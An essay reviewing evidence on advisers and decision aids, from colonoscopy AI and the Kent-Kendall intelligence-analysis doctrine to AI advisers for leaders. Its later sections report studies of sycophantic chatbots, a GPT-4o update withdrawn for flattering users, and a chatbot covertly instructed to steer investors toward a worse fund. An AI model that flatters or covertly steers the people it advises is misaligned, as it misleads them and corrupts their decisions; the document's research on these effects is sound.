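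Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at one Japanese centre for three years. Half the examination rooms had AI. Adenoma detection did not decline in the rooms without it, and doctors who were good at finding adenomas before the AI arrived continued to improve. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) puts the number of doctors at 53. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the AI system.

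A letter in the same journal, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), notes that in the Japanese data, doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the rooms without AI, and also found more of the larger adenomas there. The letter suggests that AI may draw doctors' attention away from dangerous growths and toward trivial ones. The study did not assign patients to rooms at random, so the reason may also be that sicker patients ended up in the rooms without AI.

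The evidence on trainees is even thinner. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared endoscopists in Poland who had trained with and without AI, and reported that training with AI improved their later work. But the study included only six endoscopists, so one talented trainee could have produced the difference. The result is at least plausible, because when the AI marks a growth that a trainee has overlooked, the trainee gets immediate feedback and can check it by looking.

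The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence on whether clinicians keep their skills. It leaves out the Norwegian and Japanese results, which showed no decline.

### Why loss is hard to measure

Chance alone can make a doctor seem to have lost a skill. If a doctor's true detection rate stays at 28% and she does 100 colonoscopies before using AI and 100 afterwards, the two measured rates will differ by 6 percentage points or more about a third of the time. In Norway, three of the experienced doctors got better and three got worse, which is about what chance would produce. Researchers therefore need many doctors or thousands of examinations, and patients and staff change too during the months it takes to collect them.

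Comparing the same people before and after also assumes that their performance would otherwise have stayed the same. This is reasonable for doctors with 28 years' experience but not for people who are still improving with practice, as the fact-checkers in the DeepMind study seem to have been. To separate the effects, researchers could randomly assign skilled people to work with or without an aid for a year, test everyone without it, and test them again a few months later to see whether any loss was temporary. None of the colonoscopy studies did this.

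Hospitals also have reason not to take part, because if the AI finds more adenomas, the patients of doctors assigned to work without it are worse off. Van de Sande and colleagues propose, more modestly, that hospitals schedule regular periods with the AI switched off and record performance with and without it separately. The sessions would keep doctors in practice, and over several years hospitals could see from the records whether unaided detection was falling. Simulated examinations could serve the same purpose without putting patients at risk.

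## Why intelligence analysts do not recommend policy

An analyst at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) may tell the president that a foreign army will probably attack, but is not supposed to say what the president should do about it. American intelligence agencies have worked with this rule for more than seventy years, whereas researchers have followed users of decision aids for an hour, a few months or, at one Japanese colonoscopy centre, three years. The rule provides a long record of advisers withholding recommendations on purpose, although nobody designed it as an experiment or measured its effects as a laboratory would.

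### Kent's doctrine and Kendall's reply

The rule comes mainly from Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who led a research division of the wartime Office of Strategic Services. *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949*, by Davis, describes how Kent came to it. After the war, the research staff moved to the State Department, which scattered them among its regional bureaus to work directly for the officials who made policy. Kent resigned in 1946 and wrote *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy*, published in 1949. From 1952 to 1967 he ran the CIA office that drafted national estimates.

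Kent thought good management could solve most of the problems of working under policy officials, such as trivial requests that crowd out research, but he saw no cure for one. Analysts who answer to a policymaker know which conclusions the boss would like, which makes hard questions even harder. He therefore wanted a separate organisation that would inform officials about foreign countries, point out facts they were neglecting and, if they asked, "analyze alternative courses without indicating choice". The officials, who understood American politics, would choose. Kent conceded that analysts who kept too far from policy were a greater danger than those who got too close, so he also urged analysts to seek constant guidance from the people they served.

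Willmoore Kendall, a political scientist who had briefly run the CIA's Latin American branch, reviewed the book the same year. He accused Kent and the agencies of treating the future "as a tape all printed up inside a machine", which analysts read out to planners. Kendall wanted analysts to help elected leaders change events. For example, he thought they should name the factors that would decide whether General de Gaulle returned to power in France and explain how outsiders could influence them, rather than predict the date of his return.

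Suppose analysts put the chance that one country will attack another at 40%. That figure may combine a 10% chance if the United States sends troops to the threatened country and a 50% chance if it doesn't, with a one-in-four chance that it sends them. A president who sees only the 40% can't tell how sending troops would change the risk. Kendall complained that the agencies regarded American policy as a domestic matter, so their reports never considered any policy except the one in force. Kent's doctrine would allow analysts to give the 10% and the 50%, but only if an official thought to ask.

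Davis, a CIA veteran who served under Kent, found little evidence that Kent and Kendall ever really debated, or that Kendall had much of a following. Both argued from experience, though Kendall had worked as an analyst for about a year. Kent grew more wary of policymakers as he got older, and warned a colleague that analysts who spent time with them would "begin to serve power rather than truth". Davis believed that most CIA analysts of the 1960s and 1970s shared that fear. Brown (2020) writes in *What If Sherman Kent Was Wrong?* that the US intelligence community holds little more sacred than Kent's teachings, which may be one reason it has not tested them.

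### A verdict on the facts

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets the current American rule in *Analytic Standards* (2015), also called Intelligence Community Directive 203. The standards date from 2007, and the director approved them again in June 2023, according to *IC Analytic Standards*, a summary on the agencies' public website. Under the directive, an analyst's judgments "must not be influenced by the force of preference for a particular policy". It forbids analysts to shape an assessment to advocate any policy viewpoint, but it does not forbid recommendations outright.

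British analysts have similar rules, which separate analysis from policy more explicitly. In its *Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment*, updated in January 2025, the UK government expects the most senior analysts to explore the opportunities, costs and risks of different options "without straying into policy" (PHIA, 2025). PHIA, the office of Britain's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, sets the common standards.

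| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Policy preferences | Must not influence judgments | Analysts must resist pressure, even if it is only perceived |
| Probability | Seven ranges, such as "likely" for 55% to 80% | Seven ranges on a "Probability Yardstick" |
| Options for action | Address factors that affect opportunities for action | Senior analysts may explore opportunities, costs and risks |
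| Disagreement between agencies | Tell the reader if it is significant | Tell the reader if the agencies cannot agree |

Although analysts in both countries do not recommend policy, they are supposed to judge the facts as well as present evidence. ODNI tells them that they "should not avoid difficult judgments in order to minimize the risk of being wrong". PHIA wants each judgment to contain a hypothesis, a probability in words and a time frame, so that events can prove it wrong. The UK government's *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment* warns against sentences such as "if X were to occur then Y might happen", which sound like judgments but commit the analyst to nothing. An analyst who followed Kendall would therefore have to say how likely Y was if X occurred.

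American analysts also state their confidence, which is separate from likelihood. An analyst can have high confidence that the chance of an event is about even, as with a coin toss, or low confidence in a 90% estimate that depends on one informer. ODNI forbids them from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers might confuse the two.

Analysts leave out the step from likelihood to action, which depends, as it did for the two judges, on how the official weighs the possible mistakes. Suppose analysts judge an attack on an embassy "unlikely", which in American usage means a 20% to 45% chance. An official who thinks that leaving staff in danger is nine times as bad as a needless evacuation should evacuate whenever the chance of an attack is above 10%, and so should evacuate even though an attack is "unlikely". For an official who thinks it only twice as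 bad, the threshold is 33%, which falls inside the range, so that official would need a more precise estimate.

An estimate of this kind resembles the pilots' status display, which showed a verdict on the icing but no instruction. In the fact-checking experiments, participants saw quotations without a verdict, so those experiments are weak evidence for or against the analysts' rule.

### What the rule is supposed to protect

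One reason analysts do not recommend policy is to protect their credibility. Several departments usually compete to persuade a president, and Davis argues that an analytic unit with no policy of its own can give them all "a level playing field". Congress is also more likely to trust analysts who are independent of the administration. Late in life, Kent wrote that analysts want to know everything, to be believed, and to influence policy for the good. He advised them to put influence last, because an agency that sought it could "come to seem just another policy voice" and lose the influence it had.

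The rule is also meant to keep analysts from skewing their estimates toward a policy they favour. An analyst who has recommended sanctions has a reason to find that sanctions are working. This concern is plausible, since people in other fields defend positions they have already taken. But analysts can also become attached to a forecast, which the rule does not prevent.

The last reason is that recommending a policy requires value judgments, such as whether a needless evacuation is half as bad as leaving people in danger, or a ninth as bad. An analyst's training cannot settle such questions. Unlike analysts, elected officials answer to voters for these judgments.

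Presidents still get recommendations from their cabinet and the staff of the National Security Council. The rule only separates the people who recommend policy from the people who estimate, so we can learn little from its history about how a leader would decide without any recommendations.

*Policy for promoting analytic rigor in intelligence* (Mandel, Hendriks and Irwin, 2022) surveyed 108 intelligence professionals about the American standards and found strong support for all of them. This shows that the profession accepts the standards, but not that they make estimates more accurate.

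### Irrelevance

Officials can ignore advice that does not help them decide. Davis reports that CIA analysts had a regular place in policymaking under President Eisenhower, whose National Security Council met on a schedule and took account of their estimates. President Kennedy worked more informally, and analysts often delivered their work too late. President Nixon and Henry Kissinger bypassed the analysts' work. The CIA had also moved from central Washington to suburban Virginia, where its analysts became more specialised and, Davis writes, more self-satisfied.

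By the 1990s the main complaint was that analysts were irrelevant. Davis's *Improving CIA Analytic Performance* reviews five critical reports from that decade. A Council on Foreign Relations task force called irrelevance arguably a bigger problem than politicisation, the distortion of intelligence to please those in power. A commission chartered by Congress agreed that irrelevance was the greater danger. Another task force found that policymakers outside the Defense Department too often thought intelligence analysis was unreliable, unhelpful or irrelevant, and turned instead to the media, think tanks and their own staff.

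These were the opinions of well-informed insiders, and no panel compared decisions made with and without analysts' help. Former policymakers sat on the panels, and officials whose plans the analysts had questioned may have had their own reasons to call the analysis unhelpful. Davis belonged to one of the five groups and testified to another. But Kent accepted the logic of the complaint, since he thought that intelligence nobody used was worthless. Davis reports in *Sherman Kent's Final Thoughts on Analyst-Policymaker Relations* that Kent also believed analysts were always the junior partners and had to do more of the work to keep the relationship going.

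### Policy by way of framing

Later writers who follow Kendall also doubt that an estimate can be neutral. Analysts choose which question to answer, how to define its terms, which outcome to put first and which alternatives to mention, and each choice can favour a policy. Kamenica and Gentzkow's model of a prosecutor shows that selected evidence can influence a reader as effectively as a recommendation.

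One proposed remedy is to give the reader several possible outcomes. Paul Wolfowitz, who later became deputy secretary of defense, argued in 1995 that estimates with a single outcome become a weapon for one group of policymakers, whereas estimates with several outcomes help policymakers debate. A commission on missile threats that included him recommended that analysts look beyond their best estimate and seriously consider "plausible, more menacing threats". But if analysts add only worse possibilities, readers will be more alarmed than the evidence justifies. ODNI instead asks analysts for plausible alternatives of any kind, along with signs that would make each more or less likely.

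### Opportunity analysis

Opportunity analysis, as its supporters call it, falls between estimating and recommending. Davis gives a definition from the National Strategy Information Center, a think tank, which says analysts should identify opportunities to advance American interests, the weak points of foreign leaders and movements, factors the United States can influence, and the likely results of particular American actions. Doug MacEachin, a former head of CIA analysis, compared the analyst to a football scout, who studies the opponent's strengths and weaknesses so that the coach can plan the game, rather than predicting the final score.

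Robert Gates moved the CIA's analysis closer to policy when he ran it from 1982 to 1986. He wanted every assessment to spell out what it meant for American policy, and preferably to point to a threat or opportunity. Davis, who taught experienced analysts at the time, recalls that they regularly invoked Kent's name to resist the change.

Opportunity analysis gives leaders the separate figures that Kendall wanted, such as the 10% and 50% chances of attack in the earlier example. It also makes analysis harder to distinguish from recommendation. If analysts report that troops would cut the chance of war from 50% to 10%, a reader who wants to avoid war will take it as a case for sending them. That is fair if the analysts also estimate the likely casualties and the effect on other countries, and examine diplomacy with the same care. If they examine only troops, they are in effect recommending them.

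The scout comparison also leaves out that a coach and a scout both want to win, while officials in the same government may disagree about what a good outcome would be. Davis responds that analysts may take on any question a policymaker asks, provided they weigh the evidence rigorously and consider alternatives. He would even let an analyst join a policy team for a day or a week, as long as nobody presented the resulting work as an intelligence assessment.

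### The Iraq estimate of 2002

Davis published his advice that analysts move closer to policymakers in September 2002. Within weeks the American intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most formal joint assessment, on Iraq's weapons. They judged with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was continuing its nuclear programme, although the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear question. The estimate made no recommendation about war. After the invasion in 2003, inspectors found neither stockpiles nor an active nuclear programme.

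The agencies kept to the rule and were badly wrong. Inquiries then examined whether the administration's wishes had influenced the analysts. In July 2004 the US Senate's intelligence committee "scolded" the agencies, as the Los Angeles Times (2004) put it, for describing Iraq's weapons programmes as active and dangerous. The committee found that the evidence did not support most of the main judgments, but found no sign that officials had pressed analysts to change their conclusions about the weapons. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reached much the same view in 2005, and added that analysts had worked in a climate that did not encourage doubt.

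Asking analysts whether anyone pressed them is a limited test, since they may give the answer officials expect without being told to. Paul Pillar, who coordinated the agencies' analysis of the Middle East from 2000 to 2005, described a less direct influence in *Intelligence, Policy, and the War in Iraq* (2006). He argued that the administration had already decided on war and used intelligence to justify it. Officials repeatedly asked about links between Iraq and al-Qaeda, so analysts spent their time on those links, while no policymaker asked him for an assessment of Iraq until a year into the war. Pillar was defending his own profession, but an official can steer analysts by choosing what they study, and the inquiries' question about pressure would not reveal that.

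The quarrel over al-Qaeda also resembled earlier ones. While it was in the news, Davis wrote in *Tensions in Analyst-Policymaker Relations* that the same conclusions would have applied to disputes over Vietnam in the 1960s, Soviet intentions in the 1970s and Central America in the 1980s.

Richard Betts, a political scientist who studies intelligence failures, put less weight on politics. In *Enemies of Intelligence* (2007), he argued that the best guess from the available information was that Iraq did have weapons of mass destruction, since it had used them before and obstructed inspectors. He thought the analysts' real failure was not making clear how little direct evidence they had. If he is right, they went wrong in the confidence they stated, which is what analysts are supposed to get right when they give a verdict without a recommendation.

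In *Fixing the Facts* (2011), Joshua Rovner compared Iraq with earlier disputes and concluded that leaders pressure intelligence agencies when they have publicly committed themselves to a contested policy and need the agencies' authority to win support. His account explains why the rule against recommending policy might fail when it matters most, since the reputation for neutrality that Kent wanted to protect also makes an agency's endorsement worth having.

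### Britain after the Butler Review

The British case shows how this can happen in public. In September 2002 Tony Blair's government published a dossier on Iraqi weapons under the name of the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which agrees Britain's national assessments. Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, led an official review that reported in July 2004. RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, quotes him as saying that the review found no deliberate distortion and no sign that senior members' policy concerns had influenced the committee's assessments.

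The review was more critical of what happened to the assessments afterwards. The UK government's official reply, *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2005), quotes Butler's conclusions that the dossier did not make the JIC's warnings about the limits of the intelligence clear enough, and that publishing it in the committee's name put more weight on the intelligence "than it could bear". He asked for clearer lines "between assessment and advocacy" whenever a government uses intelligence in public debate.

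Butler also saw signs of over-reaction to past mistakes. The agencies had underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and he thought such errors could lead to worst-case estimates, which then lost their caveats and became accepted wisdom. A rule against policy advocacy can't prevent this kind of mistake, because the analysts who make it have no policy in mind.

The UK government promised to keep its case separate from the JIC's assessment in any future publication. It accepted that the committee's chair should be someone "demonstrably beyond influence", probably in their last post. It also enlarged the staff who draft the assessments by about a third and set up a team to challenge them. The same reforms created the post of Professional Head, whose holder now leads a profession of more than 1,700 analysts, according to the Joint Intelligence Organisation. Most of these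 changes concerned who checks an assessment and whose name goes on it, and analysts continued to give verdicts.

### The Iran estimate of 2007

In December 2007 the American agencies published the main judgments of an estimate on Iran, concluding with high confidence that it had halted its nuclear weapons programme in the autumn of 2003. In 2005 they had judged, also with high confidence, that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. The new judgment was awkward for President George W. Bush, whose administration was pressing other governments for tougher sanctions.

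The estimate recommended nothing, but it limited the president's options. Bush wrote in his memoir, *Decision Points* (2010), that he could hardly have explained a military strike on the nuclear facilities of a country that his own agencies said had no active weapons programme. A factual finding can therefore make an action almost impossible to defend, even if the analysts never mention that action.

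A footnote defined "nuclear weapons program" as the design of a weapon and secret work on uranium. This excluded Iran's declared uranium enrichment, which could supply the material for a bomb and is generally the harder part of making one. A reader who saw only the first line could easily have concluded that Iran had stopped enrichment too. Two months later, Mike McConnell, then Director of National Intelligence, told senators that weapon design was probably the least significant part of the programme, and that he would have presented the findings differently.

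The analysts also wrote that Iran seemed to weigh costs and benefits, and that a combination of pressure and opportunities might persuade it to extend the halt. This is opportunity analysis, which identifies factors that leaders can influence. But it also supports diplomacy over force, and critics of the estimate accused the analysts of making policy.

The analysts appear to have been largely right on the central fact. The International Atomic Energy Agency concluded in 2015 that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort before the end of 2003, that some activities took place afterwards, and that there was no credible sign of any after 2009. No inquiry on the scale of the Iraq ones examined how the analysts reached their judgment. They may have resisted political pressure, as Kent hoped, but they may also have been eager to prove their independence after Iraq, which could bias an estimate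 in the opposite direction from political pressure.

### Two estimates and no comparison group

These cases can refute some strong claims. Iraq shows that withholding a recommendation does not guarantee a sound estimate or stop others from using an agency's name in a campaign for war. Iran shows that analysts bound by the rule can report a finding their president does not want, and that they can influence policy without recommending one.

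Neither case shows what analysts would have concluded if they had been free to recommend. To find out, researchers would need to compare estimates on similar questions from analysts who worked under each arrangement. Even then, if one arrangement produced correct judgments 70% of the time and the other 80%, they would need about 290 judgments from each to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Two famous estimates, one wrong and one roughly right, are consistent with almost any effect of the rule. People also remember the Iraq estimate because it was wrong, while hundreds of ordinary estimates made under the same rule have attracted no inquiry.

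One of the 1990s task forces praised Britain for involving policy officials in every step of intelligence assessment, while American analysts kept more distance from them. Both countries misjudged Iraq's weapons programs in 2002. That suggests distance from policymakers was not decisive in this case, but the two governments shared intelligence, so their errors were not independent.

Changes over time are no easier to interpret. CIA analysts moved closer to policymakers in the 1980s, but the presidents, staff and threats changed too. Rovner's comparison of several disputes is more informative because he looks for the conditions under which leaders apply pressure. But it depends on a few episodes that historians know about because somebody complained.

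### What would carry over to an AI adviser

An AI adviser could follow the form of a good intelligence estimate by stating a probability for each event, explaining the basis for its confidence, and giving a separate forecast for each option, including doing nothing. A leader could then see which part of the advice was a prediction and which part depended on a view about acceptable risk. The British practice of separating the government's case from the assessment would also be easy to apply to AI forecasts. An official who quoted an AI's forecast in a speech would publish the forecast with its caveats and take responsibility for the argument built on it.

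The protections around analysts would be harder to copy for an AI. An American analyst who suspects political interference can complain to an ombudsman, and colleagues who do not depend on the same policymaker review the work. A language model has no career to protect and no colleagues to consult, but its training may lead it to agree with its user, as seems to have happened with the chatbot that repeated physicians' diagnoses. Kent's remedy was to put analysts in a separate organisation. The nearest equivalent for an AI might be to hide the leader's preferences until the model has finished its estimate, as a hospital could hide a physician's first diagnosis from the model.

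The division of labour between analysts and policy advisers may also disappear when the analyst is an AI. A human analyst who declines to recommend a policy knows that other advisers will, but the mayor of a small town may have only the AI. If it made no recommendation, the mayor would lack advice that a president takes for granted. A chatbot user can also move from estimate to recommendation with one follow-up question. If the same model writes both, an error in the estimate will carry into the recommendation, with no separate adviser to catch it.

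An AI is easier to study than an intelligence agency in one respect, because researchers can put the same several hundred questions with known answers to a model twice, asking once for a forecast alone and once for a forecast and a recommendation, and compare the forecasts. They can also vary the policy the user claims to favour. This would provide the comparison group that Kent's rule has never had, though it would test only the adviser's estimates and not what a leader did with them.

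The main written standards for intelligence analysis, ODNI's directive and those PHIA published in March 2025, do not mention AI. ODNI's directive covers every analytic product of the American agencies, so it would apply to a text drafted by AI. PHIA's standards require analysts to keep a fully referenced version of each assessment, with the main evidence for each judgment and any contrary evidence that affects it. An analyst who could not trace an AI's conclusion to its sources would struggle to meet this requirement.

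*Communicating trust and uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence*, a study for the British national security community, argues that refusing to use AI could breach the standards, because analysts are supposed to consider all relevant information and can no longer read it all unaided. This argument more directly supports using AI to find evidence than using it to deliver verdicts. A White House framework of October 2024 barred US national security agencies from issuing intelligence analysis based solely on AI output unless they warned the reader of this. The warning concerns who produced the judgment, so an AI-generated analysis could carry it and still recommend a policy.

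## AI advisers to leaders and officials

Intelligence agencies can control what advice reaches a leader, but the effect of that advice also depends on what the leader does with it. Hardly anyone has run experiments on presidents or ministers. The nearest evidence comes from military cadets, business managers and people prompted to feel powerful.

### Power and advice

*The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See et al., 2011) reports four studies of whether power makes people take less advice. In the first, 208 people about to start business school rated their own power at work, and their coworkers rated how readily they took advice. Those who felt more powerful took less of it. But people who resist advice may be better at gaining power, so in the last two studies the researchers had participants write about a time when they had power over others, or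 a time when others had power over them, to make them feel more or less powerful.

In one of these experiments, 254 adults guessed how much money was in jars of coins, did the writing task, and then saw another person's guesses. People who had written about having power gave the advice a weight of 0.19, compared with 0.28 for those who had written about lacking power and 0.26 for those who had written about their meals. The group that had written about having power was also more confident in its first guesses, though these were no more accurate.

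The advice in that experiment was always right, but in the last study, 126 students guessed university tuition fees and saw the guesses of a random fellow student. The powerful group again gave advice less weight (0.19 against 0.25), and its final guesses were off by $10,015 on average, compared with $8,748 for the other group. See and colleagues conclude that power made people less accurate, but this difference was not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.086). A second comparison did find a significant difference. Powerful participants were $1,542 further from the truth than if they had always averaged the two guesses, compared with $498 for the others.

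A few minutes of writing is a weak substitute for years in office, and a real leader may have earned some of their confidence. But if leaders behave like these participants, they will gain little from better AI. Suppose an adviser is as accurate as the leader and makes independent errors. A leader who gives the advice a weight of 0.19 cuts their expected squared error to 69% of its level without advice, and one who gives it 0.28 cuts it to 60%. If the adviser is four times as precise as the leader, a weight of 0.19 cuts the error only to 67% and a weight of 0.28 cuts it to 54%, while the ideal weight of 0.8 would cut it to 20%.

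### Cadets and managers

Some officials already work with AI recommendations. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note in *AI Decision Support Systems* that US military systems now generate target recommendations and present commanders with ranked courses of action, although the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons does not cover these systems.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024) ran an experiment on this kind of advice with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from a picture whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

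On the easier pictures, the public switched to wrong AI advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. The paper reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure is probably too high because, judging by the trial counts, it seems to include people whose first answer already matched the AI's and who had nothing to change.

A smaller share of cadets followed wrong advice, which is better evidence but may not show good judgment about AI. The recommendations were right only half the time, so ignoring them did not reduce accuracy. In the practice rounds, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%, little better than guessing, so the cadets had more reason to trust their own judgment. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but the public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when people knew more about AI.

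The cadets responded to information about the adviser's testing, which the public ignored. They changed their answer in 8.5% of trials when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. Officers may therefore use test results if they are given them.

Rejecting a machine's advice can also be fatal. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

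In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) asked nearly 300 managers and executives to forecast Nvidia's share price. Those who consulted ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident, and their forecasts got worse. Those who talked to their peers became more cautious, and their forecasts improved. Everyone had first made a private forecast (Çelebi, 2025, *AI made executives worse at stock picking*), so answering first did not protect the ChatGPT users. But all the forecasts were for one company's shares, and if the price disappointed, anything that made people more cautious would have looked like good advice. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that ChatGPT made executives more confident than that it generally worsens their forecasts.

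A newer trial is designed to test whether good advice makes managers less careful. Rønning (2026), in *An Experimental Study of AI Decision Support and Human Judgment*, gave people with leadership experience three business cases. Half of the participants received good AI advice on the first two cases and half received none. In the third, a company has spent $90 million on an AI model that a rival has already beaten, and must decide whether to spend $10 million more on a launch that will probably lose money. The AI recommends the launch to protect the money already spent, which is a bad reason.

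All participants answer the last case before they see the advice, so the trial cannot compare the human-first and AI-first orders. When Rønning last updated the registry entry, in November 2026, data collection was complete but the entry gave no results. The trial had 102 eligible leaders instead of the planned 200, so it can reliably detect only effects of about half a standard deviation or larger.

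### How a leader's decisions differ from laboratory tasks

Leaders make few decisions of any one kind and may wait years to learn how each turned out. Over ten decisions, an AI that is right 80% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of getting seven or fewer right, and an AI that is right 60% of the time has about a one-in-six chance of getting eight or more right. Leaders therefore can't learn from their own experience how good an AI is. Somebody has to test it beforehand on many questions with known answers, which is hard for questions such as whether a ceasefire will hold.

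Many of a leader's decisions also depend on contested values. A minister may accept all of an AI's forecasts and still reject its plan to close a rural hospital, because she thinks patients' travel time should count for more.

Leaders usually get AI advice through their staff. An aide might ask a chatbot for advice, cut the answer to one page and submit it under their own name. The aide may correct the AI's mistakes, or delete its warnings to save space. Customers of the European savings bank followed AI advice more when a banker passed it on, and leaders might also follow it more when it comes through a trusted aide.

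Leaders can often postpone a decision and order more research, whereas most experiments require an answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with AI advice were less willing to admit they did not know, even when the advice was wrong and accurate answers paid more. If officials react the same way, an AI adviser could make them decide before they are ready.

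### A leader who defers

When an AI's judgment is usually better than that of the person it advises, that person has good reason to follow it, which gives power to whoever can change the AI's recommendations. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) measured this power in an online experiment run from the University of Bayreuth with 3,700 participants, 2,300 of whom acted as investors.

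Investors decided how much of a fixed income of 100 units to put into an index fund in each of six periods. They then chose between two providers of the same fund. Provider A took 2 units from each purchase and 9% of the final value, while Provider B took 6 units and 3%. Someone who invests 45 units keeps (45 − 2) × 0.91 = 39.1 with A and (45 − 6) × 0.97 = 37.8 with B, before any returns. Someone who invests 100 keeps 89.2 with A and 91.2 with B. Returns multiply both amounts by the same factor, so the same provider is better whatever the market does. Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better provider.

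Others could consult a chatbot, based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, before choosing. The researchers had told it to promote a randomly chosen provider, and the investors did not know this. Without that instruction, the chatbot identified the better provider 99% of the time.

| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
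| Chatbot, presented neutrally | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot, presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Lay person on commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Financial adviser on commission | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The neutral chatbot raised the share of good choices by over 20 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and cut it by almost 30 when it promoted the worse one. At these rates, it would do more good than harm only if it promoted the better fund more than about 55% of the time. The chatbot steered people significantly more than lay advisers did. The comparison with professional advisers is less certain because only 200 investors got advice from one.

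Disclosure did not help. In the second row of the table, investors knew that another participant, playing the bank, would earn a bonus if they made one of the two choices, but not which one. An investor who thought either choice equally likely to pay the bonus should have ignored the recommendation and checked the chatbot's arguments, but the bank's chatbot was about as persuasive as the neutral one.

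Of the investors who put in at least 67 units, 87.7% chose the better fund on their own, but only 48.4% did so when the neutral chatbot promoted the worse one. Greubel and colleagues take this as a sign that financial literacy may not protect people. But Provider B was the better choice for everyone in this group and had the lower management fee, so some may have chosen it out of habit. The result therefore does not show that experts are as easy to mislead as other people.

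The experiment is good evidence that people follow a confident AI on a question they find hard, whichever side it takes. It is weaker evidence about people with their own analysts, such as a finance minister, whose staff can calculate fees. Most investors in the experiment also sent the chatbot only one message. However, few policy choices can be settled by a calculation that an aide can check.

### An adviser that flatters

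An AI can also fail a leader by agreeing too readily, and this sycophancy needs no bank or other interested party behind it.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues reported that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who talked to a flattering AI about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers better and trusted it more.

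Rathje, Ye and colleagues found the same effect in politics. In *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (2025), 3,285 people talked to chatbots about political issues. Agreeable chatbots made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged them had the opposite effect. Participants regarded the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased. The researchers concluded that one-sided facts made opinions more extreme, while praise made the conversations more enjoyable.

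Neither study tested leaders, but See and colleagues found that power also makes people more certain, so a leader with a flattering adviser might become more certain from both the power and the flattery. The usual measure of advice-taking, the weight of advice, would not detect this because it is undefined when the adviser repeats the person's own estimate.

In the 100-case example, the person and the aid disagree in 30 cases when they judge separately. If the aid is shown the person's answer and flatters them by adopting it in half of these cases, the two agree in 85 cases instead of 70. But their shared answer is now right only 76% of the time, down from 86%, and the best score the person could reach by always choosing correctly when the two disagree falls from 90 to 80. A leader who did not know about the flattery would see an adviser that agreed with them more often, and would probably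 become more confident.

### Developers' rules on opinions

Some of the rules AI companies publish on how their models should behave address both risks. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec forbid a model from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, including by leaving out viewpoints. They also say that the facts in an answer should not change with how a user phrases the question.

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It compares Claude to a judge or civil servant, who serves people with opposing politics. Under the constitution, Claude should by default not volunteer opinions on hot-button issues, and may decline to give one when asked. But it should state plainly what the evidence shows, even if the answer is unwelcome.

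This is close to the analysts' rule, which allows judgments about facts but not about policy. But it suits an adviser poorly, because leaders routinely deal with contested questions. A mayor who asks whether to raise bus fares wants help with a decision, and rules against volunteering opinions matter less once someone asks for one. Companies that build products on these models can also change some of the defaults, so an adviser sold to governments might behave differently from the public chatbot.

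Published rules also don't guarantee that a model will follow them. OpenAI's Model Spec already contained a rule against flattery in February 2025, but in April the company withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it flattered users too much. OpenAI later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened its safeguards, and that users in early tests had liked the model. The rule against steering is limited in a different way, because it concerns the model's own agenda, and in the Bayreuth experiment the agenda came from the researchers' instructions to the chatbot.

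### Evidence only, and answering first

An evidence-only adviser suits decisions in which the leader knows something important that the AI does not, such as what a foreign president said in private. In the Google DeepMind experiment, quotations without a verdict helped people on the claims where the AI was weak. The design is less suitable when the AI is a much better judge than the leader, and leaders often lack the time to read evidence.

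This design offers little protection against a biased or flattering adviser. In about 91% of its conversations, the Bayreuth chatbot based its arguments on the providers' fees, which were relevant evidence. Rathje and colleagues found that selected facts, not praise, made people's opinions more extreme. An AI that knew what a leader wanted could make the leader's opinions more extreme by choosing which sources to list, so someone else would have to check what the list left out.

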